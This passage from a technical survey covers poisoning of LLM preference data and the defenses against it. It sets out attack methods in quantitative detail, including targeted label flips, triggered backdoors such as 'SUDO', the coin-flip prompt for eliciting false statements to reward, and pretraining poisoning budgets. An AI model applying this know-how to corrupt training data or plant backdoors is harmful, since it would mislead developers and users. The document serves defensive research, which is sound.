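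Yang and colleagues proved that the learner ends up with a nearly optimal policy for the false rewards, and that the number of changed labels has an upper limit. They tested the attack on a simulated agent in an 11-by-11 grid, not on a language model. Stepping right earned an average reward of 0.8 and stepping down earned 0.2. The target policy was always to step down, the worst of the five possible actions. The agent learned to go right without interference, but learned to go down under attack. The number of trajectories the attacker had to corrupt grew more slowly than the total number of trajectories.

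The attack changes more labels than necessary. In the grid, people should prefer a step right to the reference step down about 65 percent of the time, and the attacker wants to reduce this to 45 percent. Flipping about one label in five, always against stepping right, would be enough. The attack instead draws each label afresh, which changes about half of them, and many of these changes cancel out. A more careful attacker could get the same result with fewer than half as many changes. The attacker must also know the reward of the reference trajectory and recognize which trajectories follow the target.

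The same paper proposes a defense, R-P2R, for attackers who can change at most $C$ of the $m$ labels for any one trajectory. R-P2R raises each win rate slightly before converting it to a reward, and it raises lower rates more. This makes the learner more willing to retry actions that an attacker may have made look bad. In the simulation, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72 percent of the time under attack, the same as an undefended agent without an attack.

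That test was far too easy. Yang and colleagues' settings work out to about 8 trillion comparisons per trajectory, of which the attacker could flip about 5 million, or one in 1.6 million. Such a small change in the win rate would probably not have affected the undefended agent either, and the paper doesn't report how that agent performed under the same attack.

### Iterative DPO and votes on a model's own answers

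The three-round example is a simplified form of iterative DPO, in which the model writes new pairs after each update and trains on their labels. The example suggests that a developer's choice of reference policy and whether they pool old labels with new ones could strongly affect how long an attack lasts. Guarantees for training on fixed data don't settle this. The bounds in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cover any set of flips up to a limit, but only if the set stays fixed throughout training. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained language models over three rounds of best-of-N, but they poisoned the labels before the first round.

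*LLM Hypnosis* provides evidence from real language models. The attacker can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers, so the difficulty is first getting the model to write a false statement.

The attacker's prompt asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads or a false one on tails. An even chance works well because the model produces the false statement often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not so often that further training has little left to change. In tests of the prompt, GPT-5 gave the reply the attacker wanted 43 percent of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 47 percent and Zephyr-7B 68 percent. A second version ends the prompt with an ordinary question about the subject, so that the model learns to connect the false statement with that question.

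The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, which uses responses individually marked good or bad instead of pairs of responses. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The table shows how often the trained model chose the attacker's answer on a two-option question, and whether it produced the same content when no options were given.

| Attacker's goal | Two-option questions | Open questions |
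|---|---|---|
| Belief in a fictional animal, the "wag" | 65% | No effect at this scale |
| False financial news | 81% | No effect at this scale |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the attacker's answer 5 percent of the time for the wag and 34 percent for financial news. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The results on open questions suggest that the attack is much better at making a model choose something it can already write than at teaching it a new claim. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model asserted the false claim about wags in only 16 percent of its answers to open questions.

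For two-option questions about financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects changes the model in unrelated ways, so it doesn't cancel the attack. Honest votes would help only if they were about the same claims, and few users are likely to ask about an invented animal.

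The attack was much weaker with DPO. On the wag questions, the paper reports the attacker's choice at 11 percent relative to the model before training, and the false claim in 5 percent of open answers. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the effects as comparable to KTO's, but they do show that voting on a model's own answers can affect DPO too.

These experiments simulated one batch of feedback and then trained on it. The attacker couldn't respond to the updated model, and the experiments didn't test whether later votes from other users would reverse the change. In repeated training, if the model started to repeat the false claim, the attacker would have more chances to reward the claim, but a larger number of honest users would also see it and could vote it down.

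## How many flipped labels it takes to change behavior

The attacks on preference data described so far used poison rates from 0.3 to 30 percent. These rates are hard to compare because they are measured against all pairs in the dataset, while an attack's effect depends mostly on the pairs relevant to its goal.

### What a rate of 1 percent can mean

Suppose an attacker flips 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, always against the majority. If the goal is to make a model less polite in general, nearly every pair may be relevant. Say honest annotators chose the politer answer in 70,000 pairs. The flips reduce this to 69,000, and if all the labels were votes on one question, the fitted score gap would fall only from 0.85 to 0.80.

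Another attacker wants the model to give bad advice about one medicine, which only 2,000 pairs discuss. Honest annotators chose the accurate answer in 1,400 of those. The same 1,000 flips reverse half the labels on the topic. That leaves 400 votes for accurate answers and 1,600 against, and the gap falls from 0.85 to −1.39.

Both attacks have a poison rate of 1 percent, but the attacker needs 400 flips (0.4 percent of the dataset) to produce a tie on the medicine and 20,000 flips (20 percent) to produce one on politeness.

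### How noisy the labels already are

Attackers add their flips to data that already contains many doubtful labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates, counting a label as noisy if it disagrees with a trusted reference such as an expert's choice. The rate was 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers judging answers to MT-Bench questions, and about 30 percent for language models annotating Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For reward models, it was 26 percent on the Reddit-based SHP dataset and 35 percent on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset.

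These rates include differences of taste as well as mistakes. They are so high that flipping another 0.5 percent of labels would hardly change a developer's overall agreement statistics.

To measure the effect of random label errors, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the correct labels. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers for a summarization task and a dialogue task. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the smaller model on the resulting data with DPO. They then measured its win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

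Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model even with 45 percent of the labels wrong, although completely random labels made it slightly worse. Errors spread equally across all pairs had about the same effect as errors that fell mostly on pairs with similar scores.

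If annotators would otherwise agree unanimously, a noise rate of $q$ gives a fitted score gap of $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. This is 2.20 at 10 percent noise, 1.39 at 20 percent and 0.41 at 40 percent, so the gap shrinks most at low noise rates, where the win rate barely moves. The win rate probably changes so little there because it depends mainly on how the model ranks answers. Shrinking every gap doesn't change that ranking until the gaps are so small that chance errors in the data can reverse them.

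Real datasets already contain some wrong labels, so flipping labels at random adds less noise than the flip rate suggests. If 25 percent of labels are already wrong, flipping 40 percent at random also corrects some of them, and 45 percent end up wrong. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), randomly flipping 40 percent of labels lowered a DPO model's preference accuracy from 63.6 to 55.2 percent. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests reward models and DPO with 20 and 40 percent of labels flipped. Studies of random noise use flip rates many times higher than the most efficient attacks do.

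### Why chosen flips do more

Let $p$ be the share of honest labels that favor answer A. If every label has the same chance $q$ of being reversed, the expected share afterwards is

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2q)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of votes favor A, and flipping each vote with probability $q$ changes the expected fraction to $p'$. If $q$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so random flips weaken a preference without reversing it on average. An attacker who flips only votes for A can push A's share below one half.

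If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer A, flipping a random label removes $2p-1$ votes from A on average, because some flips add a vote for A. An attacker who flips only labels that favor A removes one vote each time. A random flip therefore does 40 percent as much damage as a chosen one when 70 percent of annotators prefer A, and 10 percent as much when 55 percent do. Choosing which labels to flip helps an attacker most when annotators are almost evenly split.

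Choosing which pairs to flip can matter even more. If an attacker flipped 1,000 labels at random in the earlier example, only about 20 would concern the medicine, and accurate answers would lose about 8 votes overall. The attacker who flipped only votes for accurate medical answers removed 1,000, about 125 times as many.

### The main results side by side

The table shows the main attacks on language models. Where a study gives only a percentage, the number of pairs is approximate. The attacks in the first five rows only flipped labels. The others also added a trigger to the prompts of the flipped pairs.

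| Attack | Training | Trigger | Choice of pairs | Poison rate (pairs) | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, one answer | Reward model only | No | Nearest to the target | 0.3% (90) | 100% success in raising the target's score |
| Wu and colleagues, one answer | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | No | Nearest to the target | 1% (300) | Policy chose the target 93% of the time, up from under 1% |
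| Wang and colleagues, RankPoison | Reward model, then PPO | No | Longer answer lost, scores close | 5% (16,500) | Answers 36% longer |
| Kusaka and colleagues, reduced RankPoison | DPO | No | Linear program | 3.5% (5,600) | Answers 27% longer |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | No | Highest DPO scores | 25% (10,600) | Similar to flipping 50% at random |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Highest DPO scores | 0.5% (212) | Harmfulness rated 3.42 out of 5 |
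| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Random | 4% (1,700) | Harmfulness rated 3.43 out of 5 |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | DPO | Yes | Random | 2% (850) | Complied with 100% of harmful requests |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Reward model, then PPO | Yes | Random | 5% (2,100) | Complied with almost none |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then PPO | Yes | Random | 5% (2,100) | Harmful answers to prompts with the trigger |
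| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Similar overall quality | 5% (3,098) | Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points |

Much of the variation comes from how narrow the goal is. Promoting one answer took about 90 flips, while making answers longer in general took about 16,500 in data from the same collection. Wu and colleagues' dataset contained many near-copies of answers, which probably made the narrow goal even easier, but they did not repeat the test without the near-copies.

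A trigger makes the target artificially narrow, because the attacker controls every label on prompts that contain it. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped 50 times as many labels. That ratio only roughly indicates how much a trigger helps, because the two results come from different models and the effects may not have been equally strong.

The number of passes through the data also matters. In the attack with 212 pairs, the harmfulness rating rose with every pass after the second, and anyone who stopped after two would have concluded that 212 pairs were too few.

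Changing the definition of success can change the required poison rate just as much. If success means a rating of at least 3, choosing pairs by DPO score works at a poison rate of 0.5 percent. If it means a rating of at least 4, the lowest successful rate in the same experiment is 4 percent. Random choice does not reach a rating of 4 at any rate tested. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, measuring the reward model instead of the policy lowers the apparent required rate by a factor of about ten.

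Models can also react very differently to the same flips. In the last row of the table, OLMo-7b lost the least helpfulness and Llama-3.1-8b lost the most.

### When the starting model is already poisoned

The two PPO results at 5 percent seem to conflict. Both studies flipped random pairs from the same harmlessness data, but only Rando and Tramèr's policy became harmful. The trigger may be one reason. Rando and Tramèr used the out-of-place word "SUDO", while *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer. The starting model may also matter. The later study's model had already trained on 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, so it may rarely have produced a harmful answer for PPO to reward.

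In the same study, the researchers also poisoned that earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, by replacing some refusals with harmful answers. Clean preference training afterwards seemed to remove the backdoor. But when they poisoned 2 percent of the refusals and then flipped 5 percent of the preference pairs, the larger models complied with harmful requests after PPO. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still resisted.

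With DPO, poisoning both stages reduced the number of flips needed. Flipping 1.5 percent of the preference pairs produced harmful answers to 92.8 percent of test requests. Flipping 1 percent of the pairs and poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusals raised this to 100 percent.

The paper treats the combined attack and the DPO attack as having the same total budget of 1.5 percent, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while half a percent of the preference pairs is about 210. The combined attack therefore changed roughly 450 records and the DPO attack about 640. The combined attack also required writing harmful answers, which an attacker who can only flip labels cannot do.

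### Whether the number or the share matters

Collecting more data makes an attack harder only if the attack needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested which is true for poisoned text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger.

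Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, but not from 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

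The extra clean data in that experiment consisted of harmless instructions and answers. There were always as many harmful requests paired with refusals as poisoned examples, and none of the refused requests included the trigger. The experiment shows that adding unrelated data doesn't weaken a backdoor much, but it doesn't test what happens when honest examples contradict the attack.

Some kinds of backdoor need more than 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents and followed them through later training. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20 percent of prompts. At 0.01 percent and below, it worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive such training.

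Nobody appears to have shown a similar near-constant number for preference labels. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who studied attacks on post-training, including Rando and Tramèr and Fu and colleagues, did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate but kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and the share of poisoned pairs rose together.

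The theory of log-linear policies suggests that the answer depends on what the additional honest pairs are about. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker's flips must add up to a vector $t$, which comes from the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. If $p_i$ is the chance that an honest annotator prefers the first answer in pair $i$, and $\sigma(m_i)$ is the chance that the target policy implies, then on average, leaving out the small penalty $\lambda$,

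$$t=\beta\sum_i\big[p_i-\sigma(m_i)\big]\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the features of the first answer minus those of the second.

On average, a pair adds nothing to $t$ when the target policy agrees with honest annotators about it. In the medicine example, honest annotators favor the accurate answer 70 percent of the time and the attacker wants a tie, so each of the 2,000 pairs contributes 0.2 of a flip. This gives the 400 flips found earlier.

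If the dataset grows tenfold with the same mix of topics, it will contain 20,000 pairs about the medicine and the attacker will need 4,000 flips, which is still 0.4 percent of the data. If all the new pairs are about other subjects, 400 flips are still enough and the share drops to 0.04 percent. An attack that uses a secret trigger resembles the second case, because honest pairs never contain the trigger. But in a neural network, pairs on different subjects affect the same parameters, so unrelated data could weaken or strengthen the attack.

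Nika and colleagues' upper limits on the number of pairs an attacker must add grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset, but an upper limit doesn't prove that larger datasets require more added pairs.

The closest experimental evidence is from *LLM Hypnosis*, where 100 poisoned examples still worked when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones on other subjects. This fits the prediction that unrelated data offers little protection. But the attacker also controlled the prompts, and the model was trained on individually rated answers, so the result may not hold for flipped labels in an existing set of preference pairs.

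## Training methods meant to withstand flipped labels

A training method is robust to $K$ flips if no set of $K$ reversed labels, however well chosen, can move its policy far from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean data:

$$\max_{|S|\le K}\; d\big(\pi_M(D^S),\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D)\big)\le B_K.$$

Here $M$ is the defended method, $D^S$ is the dataset with the labels in $S$ flipped, $d$ measures the distance between two policies, and $B_K$ is the guaranteed limit, which is useful only if it is small.

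Robustness to random noise is a weaker property than robustness to an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. It requires only that the policy approach the one trained on clean labels as the dataset grows, assuming each label is flipped independently with the same known probability $q$. A method can fully meet this requirement and still make a targeted attack more damaging.

### Losses built for random noise

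Let $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss on a pair whose labeled winner leads by margin $m$. Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{smooth}}(m)=(1-q)\,\ell(m)+q\,\ell(-m).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this biases the loss, and subtract the second term instead:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{corr}}(m)=\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(m)-q\,\ell(-m)}{1-2q}.$$

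Suppose the correct label gives margin $m$, and the dataset contains that label with probability $1-q$ and the reverse with probability $q$. Averaging the corrected loss over both cases cancels the $\ell(-m)$ terms and leaves $\ell(m)$, the loss on the correct label. The method, also known as rDPO, needs $q$ below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information and the denominator of the corrected loss is zero.

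The vote between answers A and B shows what both losses do to an attack. If a share $s$ of the labels favors A, smoothing fits the model to a share of $\frac12+(1-2q)(s-\frac12)$, and the correction fits it to $\frac12+(s-\frac12)/(1-2q)$. Of 100 annotators, 70 prefer A, and the developer sets $q=0.25$:

| What happened to the labels | Share for A | Share fitted with smoothing | Share fitted with correction |
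|---|---|---|---|
| Chance reversed 25% of them (on average) | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| An attacker flipped 25 votes for A | 45% | 47.5% | 40% |

When the flips are random, the correction recovers the true 70 percent. When an attacker chooses them, it doubles B's lead, because it enlarges any majority in the labels. Smoothing shrinks that majority but never reverses it.

The same thing happens on individual pairs. In DPO, a label's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that smoothing subtracts $q$ from this weight, while the correction adds $q/(1-2q)$. With $q=0.3$, the correction adds 0.75, no matter how strongly the model already agrees with the label. They acknowledge that the correction also pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and they rely on correct labels being more common.

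The corrected loss has a theoretical guarantee for random noise. With $d$ features and $n$ pairs, the error of a log-linear policy is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2q}\sqrt{d/n}$, so 40 percent noise requires about 25 times as much data as clean labels do. In a test on movie reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40 percent of the labels at random and scored the trained model's reviews for positive sentiment. The corrected loss reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for smoothing. The correction also helped a reward model followed by PPO, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.87 for smoothing.

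Real noise rates are unknown, so developers have to tune $q$. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the best of the four values tested was 0.1, well below the rates at which annotators usually disagree. This may be because the Bradley–Terry model already assigns some probability to disagreement when two answers are close, so a large correction would count that disagreement twice.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* uses distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to perform well on data somewhat different from its training data. Its method, DR-DPO, weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, where $\beta'$ is a setting. When $\beta'=1$, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives the recorded label. This reduces the influence of isolated mistakes, but if the model has already learned an attacker's labels, the honest labels lose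 weight. *DPO-PRO* criticizes earlier methods of this family as too conservative and computationally demanding, and allows for uncertainty only in the preferences.

### Discarding the labels that fit worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that errors are random. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and rewrites up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records, including the text as well as the labels. The core of the defense is a trimmed fit:

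1. Start with provisional reward weights, and keep the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ pairs whose labels those weights make most probable.
2. Refit the weights to the pairs that remain.
3. Repeat until the fit barely improves.

When the data covers some behavior poorly, many reward functions fit about equally well. Mandal and colleagues keep a set of plausible reward weights and look for a policy that does well even under the least favorable of them. This approach, called pessimism, stops the policy from optimizing for rewards that might only reflect a few corrupted pairs.

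The limit on how much reward an attacker can destroy depends on how well the preference pairs cover the feature space. If the pairs vary enough in every feature direction, the limit is nearly proportional to the corrupted share $\varepsilon$. If they cover only the directions that matter for the best policy, it grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 lowers the limit only by a factor of about 3. A further condition on coverage improves this rate to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

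These conditions are hard for a language model to meet. The nearly proportional guarantee needs the coverage constant to be at least $5\varepsilon$, but feature vectors of length at most 1 can't vary strongly in hundreds of directions at once. For single answers, the condition can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.2 percent with 384 features, or about 0.02 percent with 4,096.

Another limitation is that the guarantee applies to average reward, which can hide a narrow attack. In the medicine example, the attacker's 1,000 flips left 400 labels favoring accurate answers and 1,600 against them. A trimmed fit that discards 1,000 labels could easily remove the 400 honest labels favoring accurate answers, since they now fit worst. If 2 percent of prompts concern the medicine, even terrible answers to all of them would barely change average reward.

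Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in a simulated grid world with linear rewards and left fine-tuning a language model on corrupted data for future work.

### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* is designed specifically for chosen flips. Instead of asking which labels look wrong, Yang, Xu and Lai ask which labels would do most damage if they were wrong. For a log-linear policy, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector, so they can score every pair before training:

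$$s_i=\beta\|\Delta_i\|.$$

$\Delta_i$ is the feature difference between the two answers. Flipping the label only reverses the direction of $\Delta_i$, so an attacker can't change the score this way.

Trim-K sorts the pairs by score, deletes the $K$ highest, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives each pair with rank $r\le K$ a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. In the main experiment, where $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the top pair has a weight of about 0.09 and the pair at rank $K$ has almost full weight. A smaller $\tau$ brings the method closer to deletion.

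Let $F$ be the average DPO loss on the clean data and $\tilde F$ the loss that Trim-K minimizes on the attacked data. Their gradients differ by at most

$$\underbrace{b_K}_{\text{defense bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}},\qquad b_K\le\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$th highest score. The defense bias is the error that trimming causes even when every label is honest. The surviving attack is the most that $K$ flips among the remaining pairs can do. If the two add up to $E$ and the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$, the trained weights stay within $E/\mu$ of those from clean DPO, and the policies' divergence is at most $\frac12(E/\mu)^2$. Both results assume that training stays in a bounded region around the reference policy.

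The upper bound on $b_K$ is too loose to show that trimming helps, because it already includes $\frac1N\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}$, the most that $K$ flips can shift the average gradient without a defense. The case for trimming depends on the actual bias being much smaller than the bound. In the earlier dataset of 80 pairs that differ only in length, 20 pairs have a score of 3 and 60 have a score of 1. With $K=20$, the flips can shift the average gradient of undefended DPO by at most 0.75, and Trim-K reduces the surviving attack to 0.33. The bound on the defense bias is 1.0, but the actual bias is only about 0.02 at the weight that clean training reaches.

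A third component is a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ for moving away from the reference policy. It adds $\lambda$ to the curvature, so the same disturbance moves the weights less. It also increases the bias by at most $\lambda R$, where $R$ is the radius of the training region.

### What the defenses achieved

In the main experiment, Yang, Xu and Lai tested the defenses on the same 160,000 SHP pairs used for the greedy attack. They again flipped 48,000 labels, chosen at random, by largest feature difference, or greedily. The table gives each policy's divergence from the policy DPO learned from unflipped labels.

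| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest differences | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Unbiased correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
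| DR-DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The unbiased correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against the greedy attack, where its policy was almost four times as far from the clean policy as the one trained by DPO with no defense.

Trim-K nearly eliminated the effect of the attack on the largest differences because it deleted exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped. Against the greedy attack, it did worse than no defense. Only 42 percent of the greedy flips fall on the pairs with the largest differences, so trimming lowered the share of flipped labels from 30 percent to about 25 percent while deleting nearly 28,000 unflipped labels on the most informative pairs.

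Most of the protection against the greedy attack came from the penalty. Adding Trim-K to the penalty lowered the divergence by another 9.3 percent, and adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it by 4.9 percent. Deleting the same number of pairs at random gave worse results in all ten trials, so the scores contributed to the improvement.

WDPO and KLDPO, which are designed to handle differences between the people who supplied the data and those who will use the model, did best against the greedy attack. But WDPO's divergence is nearly the same in every column, as it would be for a model that ignored the labels entirely. As implemented here, WDPO adds a pull toward the reference policy. The greedy attack's target was on the opposite side of the reference policy from the clean model, so staying near the reference was bound to look good.

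Smaller experiments used 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets and the same kind of greedy attack. They measured divergence over just two answers per prompt, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
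| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5 percent of labels flipped, every method with the penalty, including Soft-Trim-K, did worse than DPO without a defense. This matters more than the results at 30 percent because 5 percent is already a large attack by the standards of RankPoison or the targeted attacks on reward models.

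The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips, which a developer won't know. On the large SHP dataset with no attack, setting $K$ to 48,000 produced a divergence of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. To test values that were too low as well, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 20 percent of the labels in the smaller datasets and varied the assumed share from 0 to 32 percent. With the penalty, both methods beat undefended DPO at every setting on all three datasets, even when $K$ was far too low. But on SHP, the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.074 to 0.039, and the best choice of $K$ brought it only to 0.036. Without the penalty, a larger $K$ generally made things worse. The researchers also tried choosing $K$ on held-out data, but this required comparison with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have.

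The nonlinear tests are very preliminary. The policy was a network with eight hidden units on top of 32 frozen features, and had 272 trainable parameters. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with Trim-K added. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. The guarantees don't cover such policies, and no test involved training a whole language model.

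### General-purpose defenses

Wu and colleagues ran four defenses designed for other kinds of data poisoning against their attacks on reward models:

- Spectral anomaly detection removes examples whose internal representations stand out.
- Meta-Sift tries to identify a clean subset by repeated training. It was too expensive to run on the language model.
- Loss filtering trains a model, removes the pairs with the highest loss (one and a half times as many as the attacker flipped), and trains again.
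- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, then uses Bayesian inference to recover likely values.

The three defenses tested on the language model had no significant effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3 percent of the labels. ALIBI did better on other tasks, and on Amazon reviews with 10 percent of labels flipped, it reduced the attack's success from 100 percent to about 60 percent for promotion and 40 percent for demotion. It also helped with two of three simulated robots and in Atari games, though many attacks that flipped 10 percent of labels still worked fairly well.

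Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to structural differences between classification and preference learning. Their language model test suggests how those differences could cause the failures. A flipped pair contains ordinary text, so a search for strange inputs would find little. Loss filtering would have removed about 135 of 30,000 pairs, and in data with thousands of disputed labels, those could easily have been honest disagreements rather than flips. The dataset also contains many near-copies of the target answer. Flips on these reinforce one another, so the model can fit them with low loss, and independent noise from ALIBI would tend to leave the flipped labels in the majority.

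### Finding flips without deleting opinions

The most direct way to check a label is to ask more people. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many judgments on each pair and taking the majority vote. How much this helps depends on how far honest people agree. Suppose 4 of 70 annotators are dishonest and always oppose the majority opinion, and honest annotators agree with each other as often as those who worked on InstructGPT, 72.6 percent of the time. If all pairs are equally contentious and annotators are assigned at random, these are the shares of final labels that contradict the honest majority:

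| Annotators per pair | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 11.5% |
| 9 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A majority vote of three annotators removes more than half of the ordinary errors but very little of the attack's effect, which still adds more than four percentage points to the error rate. A dishonest annotator wins the vote if just one honest annotator also picks the wrong label. Using nine annotators works much better but costs nine times as much as using one.

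Majority voting also discards the minority's votes, so a pair on which people split 52 to 48 gets the same label as one on which they split 95 to 5. Training on all the individual votes would preserve that difference, but the attacker's votes would then affect training even when they are outvoted.

Another option is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. *RE-PO* starts from the observation that some preference labels come from careless or even adversarial annotators. In a standard reliability model, an annotator who is right with probability $a$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is 2.2 at 90 percent, zero at 50 percent, and negative below that. If the model estimates reliability from agreement with other people, someone who sincerely and consistently holds a minority view can get a negative weight, so their vote for an answer counts against it.

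Meanwhile, a careful attacker passes a check based on agreement with the majority. If an annotator labels 430 pairs and flips only the nine that concern a particular product, their expected agreement falls from about 83.6 to 81.9 percent. Chance alone typically moves this figure by nearly two points.

A developer could also flag labels that contradict a reward model trained on trusted data. But such models disagreed with about 30 percent of honest labels in the RankPoison experiments, and RankPoison's filter avoids the flips that would contradict them most strongly. Even with the better detector from Min, Lee and colleagues, deleting the 100 HH-RLHF labels it ranked most suspicious would have removed 53 that human reviewers did not consider wrong.

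The objection about minority opinions therefore seems right for automatic deletion, at least on questions of taste or values. It is weaker where someone can check the answer, as in the medicine example. For contested questions, a developer can limit how many pairs on one subject any person labels, which reduces the influence of a few dishonest annotators without judging anyone's opinion. Wu and colleagues similarly advise spreading the work over many people. Trim-K doesn't single out dissenters either, because its scores don't depend on which answer won, though it may delete whole subjects on which the answers differ sharply.

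### Removing the incentive to lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing RLHF methods give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, and that one strategic annotator can cause arbitrarily large harm to the group's overall welfare.

If a training method ensures that no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, it is fully strategyproof. With $k$ annotators, any such method provably does $k$ times worse than the best policy for the group in the worst case. For 70 annotators, that could mean achieving one seventieth of the possible welfare.

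Pessimistic Median of MLEs fits separate reward weights to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name) and takes the median of each weight across annotators. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the plausible medians. With suitable data coverage, the method is approximately strategyproof, meaning annotators have only a small incentive to lie, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and labels grow.

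Suppose five annotators' weights on length are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. If the last one claims a weight of 3, the average rises from 0.38 to 0.80, but the median stays at 0.3. The annotator at 0.1 can move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.3, which moves it further from their true weight.

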